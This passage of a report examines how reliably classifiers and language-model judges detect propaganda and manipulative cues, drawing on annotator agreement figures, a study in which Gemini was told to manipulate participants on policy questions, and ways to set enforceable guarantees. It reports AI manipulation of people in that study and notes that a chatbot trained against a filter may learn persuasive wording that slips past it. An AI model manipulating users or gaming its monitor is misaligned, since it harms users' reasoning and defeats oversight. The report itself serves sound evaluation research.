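To enforce a ban on all 23 techniques, a classifier only has to detect whether a sentence contains any of them. The best macro-F1 on this task was 0.741 for English and 0.778 for Arabic. When systems had to mark the words and name the technique, the best scores fell to 0.255 for English and 0.421 for Arabic. A developer who only blocks or releases text can therefore expect a much better match with human labels than one who wants to show users which words broke the rule.

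Even the yes-or-no score depends on where the test sentences come from. Kmainasi and colleagues trained a model on their enlarged English collection to decide only whether a sentence was propagandistic. It scored 0.711 on new test sentences but 0.593 on an older English test set with the same kind of label. Training on several tasks in both languages raised the score on the older set to 0.685. News sentences from two related collections are much more alike than news and chatbot replies, so a score on news may not carry over to chatbot replies.

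Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026), in *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*, tried to improve language models by having them reason in writing before they mark a passage. They used 1,266 news articles about two political disputes in India, in which annotators had labeled 3,922 spans using a set of 20 techniques. A model explained which words in an article expressed a technique and then extracted them. They kept a new explanation only if its spans matched the human labels better than the previous version's. Over 25 rounds, they reused the explanations as examples for other articles.

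Their best macro-F1 was 0.364, with partial credit for overlapping words. A model trained directly on the labels scored 0.412. On the English news corpus that Da San Martino and colleagues introduced, these scores fell to 0.200 and 0.235, respectively, and an existing method for improving prompts scored 0.233.

Afroz and colleagues also measured agreement between annotators by overlap, which allows a rough comparison with the models. Annotators scored 0.63 against each other on 20 Indian articles, well above either model. The comparison uses only 46 spans. The researchers deliberately included ambiguous cases, so people may agree more on ordinary articles and the real gap may be larger.

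The ranking of the two models depends on the measure. Afroz and colleagues describe the directly trained model as an upper bound for their method, but on the measure used in the SemEval competitions, it scored 0.210 on the Indian articles and their method scored 0.277. A developer comparing how well classifiers match human labels therefore needs to specify how much credit a partly correct span received.

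### Telling propaganda from neutral articles

Scores are much higher when a classifier judges whole articles and the examples are blatant. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) had three language models write news articles from one-sentence claims. They used one prompt to request an extreme viewpoint, selective facts and a passionate, urgent tone, and another to request neutral reporting that presented all viewpoints evenly.

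Three annotators then judged whether articles written by Llama 3.1 were propaganda, without seeing the classifier's labels. Annotator 1 labelled 200 articles, and annotators 2 and 3 labelled 100 each. Annotator 1 had a kappa of 0.85 with annotator 2 and 0.81 with annotator 3. The classifier's kappas with annotators 2 and 3 were 0.97 and 0.91, so again a classifier agreed with human annotators more than a fellow annotator did.

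Part of the reason is that the prompts produced two very different kinds of article. The classifier had also been trained partly on these three people's labels. They had earlier labelled 500 news articles, and their kappas rose from 0.62 and 0.60 to 0.87 and 0.84 after they discussed their disagreements and labelled the articles again. The researchers added 481 of those articles to the classifier's data. An auditor who had not taken part in the discussions would probably agree with the classifier less.

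The classifier's apparent error rate also depends on which annotator's labels it is compared with. In one batch of 100 articles, the classifier flagged 41 as propaganda. Annotator 2 agreed with all 41 flags, but annotator 1 agreed with only 35, so about 15% of the flags were wrong by that annotator's labels.

The classifier also flagged 0% of the articles GPT-4o wrote under the neutral prompt, 14% of Llama 3.1's and 25% of Mistral Small 3's. Jose and colleagues count these as misclassifications, but the models may sometimes have failed to write neutrally. People would have to read the flagged articles to tell which were classifier errors.

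### Do classifiers do best on the techniques that annotators find easy?

If annotator disagreement were what limited classifiers, they should score highest on the techniques that people label most consistently. Jose and colleagues provide a partial test. They trained a separate classifier for each of six common techniques on sentences from the 2019 news corpus, then compared how many times the classifiers and the annotators found each technique in the 200 Llama articles. The kappas below are weighted, so small differences in counts lower them less than large ones.

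| Technique | F1 on the news corpus | Kappa between people | Kappa between classifier and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag-waving | 0.92 | 0.62 and 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.49 |
| Name calling | 0.84 | 0.62 and 0.63 | 0.45 to 0.52 |
| Loaded language | 0.80 | 0.66 and 0.77 | 0.70 to 0.75 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.79 | 0.77 and 0.78 | 0.45 to 0.52 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.78 | 0.56 and 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.60 |
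| Doubt | 0.76 | 0.30 and 0.46 | 0.03 to 0.37 |

The two techniques that annotators disagreed about most, doubt and exaggeration, also have the lowest F1 scores. The other four don't follow this pattern. Annotators agreed most about appeals to fear, but the classifier for fear scored lower than those for flag-waving and name calling.

The classifier's F1 of 0.76 for doubt looks high for a technique on which people barely agreed, but it may not show that a classifier can learn a label despite heavy disagreement. On the Llama articles, the classifier agreed so little with people that Jose and colleagues dropped doubt from their analysis. They examined its output and found that it mainly flagged questions. Many expressions of doubt in the news corpus are probably questions, so this shortcut would produce a good score there without helping much on new text.

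The main model of Kmainasi and colleagues, trained on several tasks at once, detected doubt poorly even in the original kind of text, with an F1 of 0.135 in English and 0.080 in Arabic. Its English F1 for appeal to fear or prejudice was lower, at 0.121, although annotators in the 2023 campaign seldom disagreed about that label when they had marked the same words.

How often a technique occurs seems to affect the model's score at least as much as how well people agree on it. In English, the same model scored 0.440 for loaded language, which appears in 441 test sentences, and 0.291 for name calling, which appears in 291. It averaged 0.009 across the 11 techniques with fewer than 20 test sentences each. But frequency doesn't fully explain the scores either, since in Arabic the model scored 0.521 for questioning the reputation and 0.272 for exaggeration, which is more common.

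Results for the Doubt label are therefore poor evidence about whether annotator agreement limits how well a classifier can score. A classifier can score badly on a label that people apply consistently because it has seen few examples, and well on a disputed label because it has learned a pattern specific to one corpus. A fair test would give the classifier the same number of examples of each technique, then compare it with people on the same new texts using the same measure.

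The last two columns of the table come closest to such a comparison. For appeal to fear, the technique nearest to an appeal to bias, the annotators' kappa was about 0.77 and the classifier's was at most 0.52. Disagreement between people can't explain that gap. Jose and colleagues found that the classifier had trouble distinguishing appeals to fear from factual reporting, such as an article on when the next big earthquake might hit the west coast. The flag-waving classifier reacted to phrases such as "our state", even in a message of relief and prayer after an earthquake.

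Even these kappas may overstate how well the classifiers match annotators, because they measure agreement only on how many times a technique occurs in an article. If an annotator finds three appeals to fear and the classifier flags three other sentences as appeals to fear, the two count as agreeing perfectly.

### Google DeepMind's test of a judge

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on chatbot replies in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, consulted experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics before choosing eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, othering and maligning (attributing bad qualities to an out-group), false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, and casting doubt on the user's own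 perception.

Some of these cues resemble techniques in the propaganda corpora but are defined more narrowly. An appeal to fear counts only if it provokes excessive emotion by exaggerating a real danger or inventing one. Maligning includes blaming a group without sufficient justification. Judging either cue therefore requires knowing how serious the danger is or whether the blame is fair, as a relevance rule also would.

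The judge was a language model with a few worked examples in its prompt. To validate it, the researchers assembled 499 chatbot turns from 271 conversations, some with real people and others with a model playing the user. They collected 5,401 annotations from crowd workers and further labels from experts and their own team. They describe three checks in an appendix but do not say how they divided the 499 turns among those checks.

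| Check | Replies | Who labelled them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear examples | Clear cases with and without each cue | Two to five outside experts, all university professors | Accuracy 0.948, precision 0.928, recall 0.938 |
| Challenge set | Up to 100 replies per cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged | Two people per reply, using written definitions and examples | Accuracy 0.573, precision 0.699 |
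| Expert comparison | A small number of replies from the challenge set | Domain experts | Alpha 0.15 with the judge, −0.046 with laypeople |

On clear examples, the judge found about 94% of the cues that humans had labelled (recall), and about 93% of its flags matched the human labels (precision).

Neither accuracy figure applies to ordinary chatbot replies. The clear examples leave out doubtful cases, while the challenge set leaves out any cue the earlier judge missed, as well as obviously harmless replies, which are the easiest to get right. Accuracy on everyday conversations could be well above 0.573, but they could also contain cues that neither version of the judge would detect.

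The researchers don't report recall for the challenge set, but the other two figures limit it. Out of every 1,000 verdicts, 573 were right and 427 were wrong. Suppose all 573 right verdicts were flags. At a precision of 0.699 there would also have been about 247 false alarms, and the other 180 errors would have been missed cues. The judge would then have found 573 of 753 cues, or 76%. If some of its right verdicts were on replies without the cue, it found an even smaller share. (This assumes that the researchers calculated accuracy and precision over the same verdicts.)

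By the same arithmetic, if the judge flagged more than about 37% of the replies in the challenge set, a program that flagged every reply would have been at least as accurate. The judge probably did flag more than that, since an earlier version had flagged all of them.

The 0.573 is harder to interpret because experts agreed with laypeople slightly less than chance would predict. This makes the lay labels a doubtful standard for deciding when the judge was wrong. If the judge and the laypeople disagreed about whether a warning was exaggerated, either could have been right.

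Akbulut and colleagues take the experts' higher agreement with the judge as a sign that the judge has captured a "more stable, albeit conservative" idea of the cues than laypeople have. An alpha of 0.15 is weak support for that, and it comes from a small number of difficult replies. The researchers don't report how much the experts agreed with one another on those replies. If the experts disagreed, no judge could have matched them all.

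### Flagged replies and changed minds

The researchers used the judge to measure how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues with real people. In this part of the study, 3,603 participants in Britain, the United States and India rated their support for a policy, such as allowing the police to use live facial recognition, from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the policy with the model, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side, while others read cards with one-sided arguments.

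When the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues, the judge flagged 30.3% of its replies. When they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation, the judge flagged 8.8%. The most common cues were appeals to fear, othering and maligning, and appeals to guilt.

The judge's errors affect these rates more than they affect the comparison between them. If lay raters would reject three in ten flags in each group, as in the challenge set, the rates would fall to about 21% and 6%, but the first would still be more than three times the second. The comparison would be misleading only if the judge's error rate differed greatly between the two groups.

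The judge doesn't seem to raise many false alarms about plain answers. It flagged 1.9% of replies in simulated conversations where the researchers asked the model only to help the user reach a decision, a low rate even if every flag was wrong. But replies that argue strongly for a policy without manipulating anyone are harder to classify, and these control conversations probably contained few of them.

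Telling the model to manipulate tripled the rate of flagged cues but made little or no difference to how many people changed their position. About 49% of the people whom the model tried to move to the other side changed sides when it was told to manipulate, compared with 46% when it had only the hidden goal, and the difference wasn't significant. Talking to the model had an effect, since only 31% of people who read the cards changed sides.

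Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end with the participant moving towards the model's position, while those with othering or doubt about other sources were more likely to. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct these results for multiple comparisons. The model may also have appealed to fear when participants were already resisting, in which case the appeals would be associated with the failure to persuade them but would not have caused it.

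Judge errors could also make a real relationship look weaker. If the judge misses some appeals to fear and flags some factual warnings, the conversations labeled as having the cue become more like those labeled as lacking it, and any difference in outcomes shrinks. The weak link between cues and outcomes therefore doesn't show that the cues are harmless. Akbulut and colleagues argue that attempts to manipulate are harmful in themselves, whether or not they succeed, because they undermine a person's ability to reason.

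The study also tested financial and health decisions, but the researchers did not run the judge on those conversations because they had validated it only on public policy. In the financial task, participants who talked to the model told to manipulate were significantly more likely to strengthen their initial preference than those who talked to the other version. So the finding that more cues had little effect may not hold for every topic.

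### Does a consistent judge apply the right rule?

Developers can set up a language model to give nearly the same verdict each time it judges the same reply. This is useful because two users who receive identical replies should be treated alike. But consistency doesn't show that the judge is applying the rule its developer wrote.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 chatbot answers appeal to bias. A judge flags every answer that mentions a danger to children, real or not. It flags 200 answers, including 60 of the 100 appeals to bias. If it gives the same verdicts on a second run, its kappa with itself is 1, even though its kappa with the correct labels is only 0.31.

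Agreement between different models has the same weakness. If a second judge also tends to flag answers that mention dangers to children, and shares 190 of the first judge's 200 flags, their kappa is 0.94. Language models learn from much of the same text, so two models may well associate the same words with manipulation. A developer who compared only the two judges would think they were very accurate, although each is wrong about 18% of the answers.

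Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement. If every answer has a correct verdict, then whenever two judges disagree about whether an answer breaks the rule, exactly one of them is wrong. Two judges who disagree on 20% of answers must therefore have an average error rate of at least 10%. High agreement doesn't show that the error rate is low, because both judges can be wrong about the same answers. The two judges above disagree on just 2% of answers, which proves only that their average error rate is at least 1%.

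Language-model judges sometimes disagree about whether an answer follows a developer's written rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues had three models from different companies judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's *Model Spec*, and the judges agreed only moderately. The answers were to deliberately difficult requests that set two legitimate values against each other, so judges would probably agree more about everyday answers.

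When judges disagree in this way, one may have misapplied a clear rule, or the rule may support both readings. For example, a ban on exploiting biases might or might not cover a true statistic that a chatbot repeats because it is frightening. One judge could block the statistic every time while another always allows it. Running either judge again wouldn't settle the question, because the chatbot's developer has to decide what the rule means. If a company uses only its own model as the judge, as in the main measure of *SpecEval*, it may never notice that the rule can be read both ways.

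A language-model judge can explain a technique correctly and still apply it to the wrong sentence, so its explanation isn't proof that its label is right. Afroz and colleagues asked nine of their trained annotators to rate samples of the model's reasoning before and after the 25 rounds of refinement. The share of "good" ratings, meaning that the reasoning applied the intended technique without mixing in others, rose from 0% to 83%. Yet the method's best score for finding the right words was still 0.364.

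Changing the prompt is a harder test of consistency than repeating it. When Kmainasi and colleagues asked the small Qwen2.5 model only whether an Arabic text was propagandistic, its macro-F1 was 0.439. The score rose to 0.642, with no extra training, when they also asked for the techniques and spans and had the model reason before answering. A judge could therefore give the same verdicts every time a prompt is repeated and still give very different ones when the prompt changes.

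A developer can find out which rule a judge applies by changing one fact at a time, for instance by testing it on the earlier reply about the vaccine and then on the same reply about a herbal tea. A judge applying a relevance rule should allow the first and block the second. A judge that blocks both is probably reacting to the form of the appeal, even if its prompt includes an instruction to consider whether the appeal is justified.

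The developer should also make changes that are irrelevant under the rule, such as turning a statement into a question or replacing one political party with another. If the verdict changes, the judge is using something that isn't in the rule. Someone still has to decide the right verdicts for these pairs, but people who disagree about real examples can often agree on invented ones, because the developer can specify all the relevant facts.

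## What can a classifier enforce when annotators disagree?

A developer who wants to ban appeals to bias has to act before everyone agrees on what they are. The developer can narrow the rule to what people agree on, or decide in advance whose judgement counts when they disagree. The five responses below use one or both of these approaches, and each lets the developer promise something different about the chatbot.

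### Keep only the techniques people agree on

The simplest response is to measure agreement separately for each technique and ban only those above a limit, such as Krippendorff's 0.667.

That limit may leave a classifier very little to enforce. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took 14 concepts from published studies in political science and independently labelled 100 texts for each. Their alpha was 0.869 for negative campaigning but −0.022 for emotive rhetoric, which is probably the concept closest to an appeal to bias. Only three of the 14 concepts had an alpha above 0.667, and two of those were topics (taxes and fiscal policy).

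A developer should try rewriting the guideline before dropping a technique. Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions, exclusion rules and advice on mixed cases for one concept, and their agreement rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64. Part of the rise may have come from rereading the same texts under rules they had written themselves. But most of the recent language models they tested, which had no memory of the texts, also produced labels closer to theirs under the new wording.

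Alpha, like kappa, can also be low just because a technique is rare. For four of the 14 concepts, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and alpha was below 0.45 despite raw agreement above 85%. To avoid dropping a technique for this reason, the developer needs a test set with plenty of examples of it.

The main drawback of dropping a technique from the ban is that the chatbot may use it. If the developer drops appeals to fear because annotators disagree too much about them, a chatbot that has learned to avoid name calling can frighten people instead.

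A related approach keeps every technique but trains the classifier only on texts that annotators agreed about. Plank warns that this wastes data and can make a classifier worse. The classifier would also have to judge contested replies once the chatbot was in use, without having seen any in training.

### Let a named panel decide

A developer can define a violation as whatever a particular panel says it is. For example, a reply might count as a violation if at least three of five named people flag it under version 4 of the guideline. Every reply then either is or isn't a violation, even if the panel is split.

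*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) uses a similar arrangement to check automatic labels. Five annotators from different institutions judged the same inputs under three written criteria, with examples to distinguish them. The researchers used the majority answer as the human label, but excluded inputs where the majority was uncertain or answers tied for most common. A ban needs a default for such cases, for instance when two members say yes, two say no and one is unsure. Setting that default is a policy choice between risking manipulation and losing a possibly useful answer.

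The panel's verdicts may also drift as members leave or get used to a style of writing. A developer can check for this by mixing replies the panel has already judged into its new work and counting how many verdicts change.

A more basic problem is that the definition doesn't resolve disagreements with people outside the panel. An auditor using a different panel and guideline could reject many of the developer's verdicts, much as the teams that labelled Facebook posts about Gaza disagreed with one another.

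Five people also can't read every reply a chatbot writes. The developer still needs a classifier to predict what the panel would say.

### Predict how many people would object

A classifier can predict the share of people who would flag a reply instead of giving one verdict, and the developer can block replies above a chosen share. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each annotator would rate a comment's toxicity, using the text, the annotator's identity and the groups they belonged to. A developer specifies characteristics such as gender, race or politics for the 12 seats of a jury. The model draws many juries that fit, predicts each juror's rating and takes the median of the juries' average ratings.

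Jury learning predicted individual annotators' ratings with an average error of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that gives each comment one rating. When predicting the average rating of ten people, jury learning had an error of 0.27 and the ordinary classifier 0.41. Among the racial groups reported, the ordinary classifier was least accurate for Black annotators, with an error of 1.12, which jury learning cut to 0.65.

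Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. Most chose juries far more diverse than the people who had labelled the data. This changed 14% of the classifications, so the choice of jurors partly determines what the rule forbids.

Individual annotators have been hard for other systems to predict. Since 2021, the Learning with Disagreements competitions have tested systems on data that keeps every annotator's label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third competition, in which one task was to predict whether particular people would find a reply on social media ironic. The best system was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer.

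Systems also had to predict the share of annotators who would call each reply ironic. The best system was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a baseline that predicted the same typical split for every reply. These figures are half the published ones because the organisers' measure adds the errors for both labels. Some of this error is unavoidable because only about five people rated each reply. If 30% of the population would call a reply ironic, a system that predicted exactly 30% would still miss the share among five random people by about 17 points on average.

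Leonardelli and colleagues point out that all the annotators in the test also appeared in the training data. The results therefore don't show whether a system could predict a new panel's judgments.

Language models trained to reason may be a poor choice for predicting how annotators will split. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared such models with ordinary ones built on the same base, using texts on which at least a third of annotators took the minority view. The reasoning models came closer to the true split in only 18% of the comparisons. Ni and colleagues note that these models learn from tasks with one right answer. The models they tested are now old, but a developer should check a newer one for the same weakness before relying on its predictions.

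The choice of threshold can matter more than the accuracy of the predictions. Suppose five annotators judge six replies:

| Reply | Annotators who flag it | Violation if any of five flags it | Violation if at least four do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This price ends at midnight", when it doesn't | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| "Everyone on your street has switched. Don't be the last." | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| "Burglaries nearby have doubled, and families like yours are usually next." | 3 | Yes | No |
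| "Nine in ten doctors recommend this vaccine, and waiting puts your children at risk." | 2 | Yes | No |
| "Most customers choose the larger size." | 1 | Yes | No |
| "The shop opens at nine." | 0 | No | No |

Five of the six replies count as violations under the first threshold and two under the second, although the replies and everyone's opinions stay the same. A company that switched from the first threshold to the second could report that violations had fallen by 60%.

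Each threshold also produces a different kind of error. If each annotator has a 10% chance of flagging a harmless reply, at least one of five will flag it 41% of the time, and four or more almost never will. But if 60% of all possible annotators would flag a reply, four or more of a random five will flag it only 34% of the time, so requiring four flags would usually release a reply that most annotators consider manipulative.

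Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, gives a formula for choosing the threshold from the costs of the two errors:

$$t^* = \frac{C_{fp}}{C_{fn} + C_{fp}}$$

Here $C_{fp}$ is the penalty for blocking an acceptable text and $C_{fn}$ is the penalty for releasing a violation. If releasing a violation is five times as bad as blocking an acceptable text, the threshold is 1/6, and one flag from five annotators is enough to block. If blocking an acceptable text is three times as bad as releasing a violation, the threshold is 3/4, and blocking requires four flags. The formula treats the share of people who flag a text as the probability that it is a violation. Yadav acknowledges that this is a modelling choice, because an even split may reflect a conflict of values rather than a 50% chance of error.

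### Send contested replies to people

A classifier can decide the clear cases and pass the rest to human reviewers. To do that, it has to recognise which replies people would disagree about.

A classifier's confidence can be a poor guide to how much annotators disagree. Yadav tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 online comments, each labelled with the share of raters who had called it toxic. The model's uncertainty about its own answer was no better than chance at identifying the most contested comments, scoring 0.46 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its uncertainty across six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, was a better signal and scored 0.75.

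The advantage was smaller in a comparison on 435 comments, where the scores were 0.61 and 0.56, and the method made specialised toxicity classifiers worse. The model's confidence also better predicted which automatic decisions would do damage. So a developer has to decide whether to send reviewers the replies that people disagree about or the ones where a mistake would do the most damage.

Another signal is disagreement among one language model's answers to different prompts. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, gave a model five prompts, each stressing a different concern, such as harm, free expression or the law. To find the texts that divided people most, they checked whether at least four of the five answers agreed and how similar the written reasons were. On 1,000 items from a hate-speech corpus, combining these two measures scored 0.72, compared with 0.66 for counting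 the votes alone. They caution that the five answers may share blind spots because they come from the same model.

Comparing separate models helps find contested texts, but the models still agree on many of them. For the concepts that people labelled more reliably, Nakamura and colleagues found that two of their 13 models would disagree on about 25% of the texts that divided people, against 7.5% of the texts that didn't. A developer who reviewed only the models' disagreements would therefore miss about three-quarters of the contested texts.

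Human review can also take a lot of time. In *A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation Using Multi-LLM Consensus* (2025), several models classified pieces of computer code, and the share that needed human review rose with the difficulty of the task to about 67%. Even if only 2% of replies needed review, a chatbot that sends a million a day would produce 20,000 for people to check. At a minute each, that would take more than 330 hours of work a day with one reviewer per reply, and five times as much with a panel of five.

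A user in the middle of a conversation can't wait for a panel either. A developer can instead have the chatbot write a new reply whenever the first is contested. This costs less than review and is fairer than deleting a person's post, since no person wrote the discarded draft. But the chatbot may answer questions about vaccines or crime so cautiously that it leaves out frightening facts people need.

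Human reviewers don't necessarily know the right answer. Yadav describes passing a text to them as a shift of authority, because a truly contested text may have no objective answer.

### Replace the broad rule with checkable conditions

Some appeals to bias contain a claim that a program can check. A shop could forbid its chatbot to state a deadline for an offer unless the shop's records contain the same deadline, or to say that most customers choose a product unless sales figures show that they do. People who disagree about whether "This price ends at midnight" is manipulative can still check whether the price ends at midnight.

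Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, similarly argue for starting with narrow properties. Their examples include machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens. They think a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is hard to formalise, partly because people disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

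The rule about deadlines still needs some interpretation. "Hurry, these won't last" suggests a deadline without giving a time, so a language model has to classify it as a deadline or not. The developer can avoid this by letting the chatbot mention deadlines only through a fixed template that a program fills in from the records. This makes the check very reliable but the chatbot's language stilted.

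Checkable conditions catch false urgency and invented popularity, but they miss true statements that a chatbot uses to frighten or rush people. A shop could set a real deadline every night and renew the offer every morning. The burglary reply would pass if the crime figures were right, even if the chatbot mentioned them only to sell an alarm.

### What would a guarantee say?

Each response changes the promise a developer can make:

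| Response | A promise it could support |
|---|---|
| Keep only agreed techniques | Few replies contain the techniques on this published list |
| Let a named panel decide | A majority of this panel would flag few replies under this version of the guideline |
| Predict how many people would object | Few replies would be flagged by at least four in five people from this population |
| Send contested replies to people | This panel would flag few of the replies we sent without review, and we reviewed this share of the total |
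| Use checkable conditions | The chatbot states no deadline that differs from the shop's records |

A developer could keep any of these promises even if the chatbot sometimes appealed to bias. The developer also needs to replace "few" in the first four promises with a number, which they can estimate from a sample.

Suppose the developer draws 3,000 replies at random from those its chatbot sent last month, and its panel reads them all and flags none. If the panel would flag a share $v$ of all the replies, the chance of finding none in the sample is $(1-v)^{3000}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $v$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

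$$(1-v)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

An auditor might use another qualified panel that reads the guideline differently. Suppose the developer's panel catches only 40% of what the auditor's panel would flag, as with the two annotators in the first section. If the auditor's panel would flag a share $w$ of all replies, the developer's panel would flag at least $0.4w$. The developer's panel would flag at most 0.1% of replies, so $w$ can be as high as 0.25%. For a chatbot that sends a million replies a day, the bound rises from 1,000 violations a day to 2,500.

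These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The sample is random and covers every kind of reply in the promise. A sample of short English conversations says nothing about long ones or other languages.
- The panel judged all 3,000 replies itself. If a classifier judged them, the bound applies only to what the classifier would flag.
- The chatbot, its users and the guideline stay the same after the test.
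- The developer tested once. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of a clean sample, so a developer who draws 20 samples has a 64% chance of getting at least one clean one to publish.
- The 40% applies to these replies. If the two panels were compared on blatant examples, their overlap on ordinary replies may be much lower.
- The 40% is exact. If it comes from only 100 replies that the auditor's panel flagged, the true overlap could be about 30%. Allowing for the uncertainty in both numbers raises the bound to about 0.4%.

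Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar warning about self-driving cars. A million miles without a driver stepping in suggests a low failure rate on the same kind of road, but that estimate may stop being valid if other drivers start behaving more aggressively around the cars. Chatbot users also change their behavior, and some look for ways around a filter.

Ambiguous replies can add far more uncertainty than sampling error. Nakamura and colleagues propose counting ambiguous texts both ways, first as if none had the label and then as if all did. Suppose the panel finds no clear violations among the 3,000 replies but marks 60 that people could reasonably judge either way. The violation rate in the sample is then between 0% and 2%, and the upper figure is 20 times the 0.1% bound. A developer who publishes only the 0.1% is counting all 60 ambiguous replies as non-violations without saying so.

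### Why a proof about the classifier is not a proof about appeals to bias

A developer can also prove some things without sampling. If a program releases a reply only when the classifier's score is below 0.5, engineers can prove that no reply scoring 0.5 or higher reaches a user. But the proof doesn't show that replies with low scores are free of appeals to bias.

In Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, such a guarantee has three parts: a specification of what is acceptable, a model of how the system affects the world, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification according to that model. The guarantee is only as good as the specification. The framework ranks specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would capture everything people want. A pool of human judges is level 1, and a rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets is level 2. At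 level 4, the rule is written in formal logic but uses neural networks to recognise human concepts. A proof at that level can show that the system follows the logic, but it has to take as given how the networks classify each concept.

For example, the doubt classifier in the last section mainly flagged questions. A developer could prove that no released reply had triggered it, but that would mostly show that the chatbot asks few questions. The chatbot could still cast doubt on people in plain statements.

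The gap may grow if the developer trains the chatbot to pass the filter. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a measure can track a concept well in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the measure. The chatbot may learn wording that persuades in the same way but scores below 0.5. Any error rate measured before that training would no longer apply.

A second classifier trained on the same panel's labels will probably miss many of the same replies as the first. If each misses 10% of violations, the pair still misses 10% in the worst case, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

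Dalrymple and colleagues note that without a model of the world, developers can verify only how outputs relate to inputs, not what happens afterwards. Even a perfect proof about a text would therefore not cover its effects. This matters because, in the studies described earlier, manipulative cues were only weakly linked to whether people changed their minds.

### Courts and moderators enforce contested standards

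Demanding so much agreement may seem unreasonable, because the law works even though judges often disagree about whether a driver took reasonable care or an advertisement was misleading. It works because courts have procedures for reaching a decision: each side presents its case, the judge gives reasons, a higher court can correct mistakes, and earlier decisions guide later ones. Social media companies enforce disputed rules on harassment in a partly similar way. Gordon and colleagues cite research suggesting that users see contested decisions as more legitimate when juries of fellow users make them, and they mention Facebook's Oversight Board as a body that sets precedents.

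A developer can do much of this by publishing its guideline, appointing a panel that includes outsiders, and having the panel explain its decisions on difficult replies. If the panel allows the reply about the vaccine because the facts are right and the parent asked, that decision can guide later ones and be added to the prompt of a language-model judge. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find cases where two versions of a specification give different results. The panel could settle these cases before any user encounters them.

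A developer can also let an automatic check block a chatbot's reply on weaker evidence than a court would need to fine a company. Blocking a reply punishes nobody, and the chatbot can usually write another.

Precedent is harder to automate because following an earlier case requires deciding which differences matter. A judge can see that a decision about one vaccine also covers another of the same standing but not a herbal tea. A classifier trained on the panel's decisions may learn only that replies mentioning doctors are allowed. The paired replies described in the last section can reveal such mistakes, but people still have to correct them.

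Few people would appeal the classifier's mistakes, because they often wouldn't know about them. Someone who loses in court knows it, and a user knows their post was removed if the platform tells them. But a person who was manipulated may never notice, and someone whose useful answer was blocked sees only the replacement. The developer would therefore have to send random samples of both released and blocked replies to an independent panel.

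Courts show that a society can enforce a standard without full agreement on what it means, but they don't guarantee a limit on how often people violate it, such as fewer than one careless driver in a thousand. Similarly, a developer who relies on procedure can say who decided, under which rule and how to challenge the decision. But to estimate how often the chatbot breaks the rule, the developer still has to choose a panel and measure how much other qualified panels would disagree with it.
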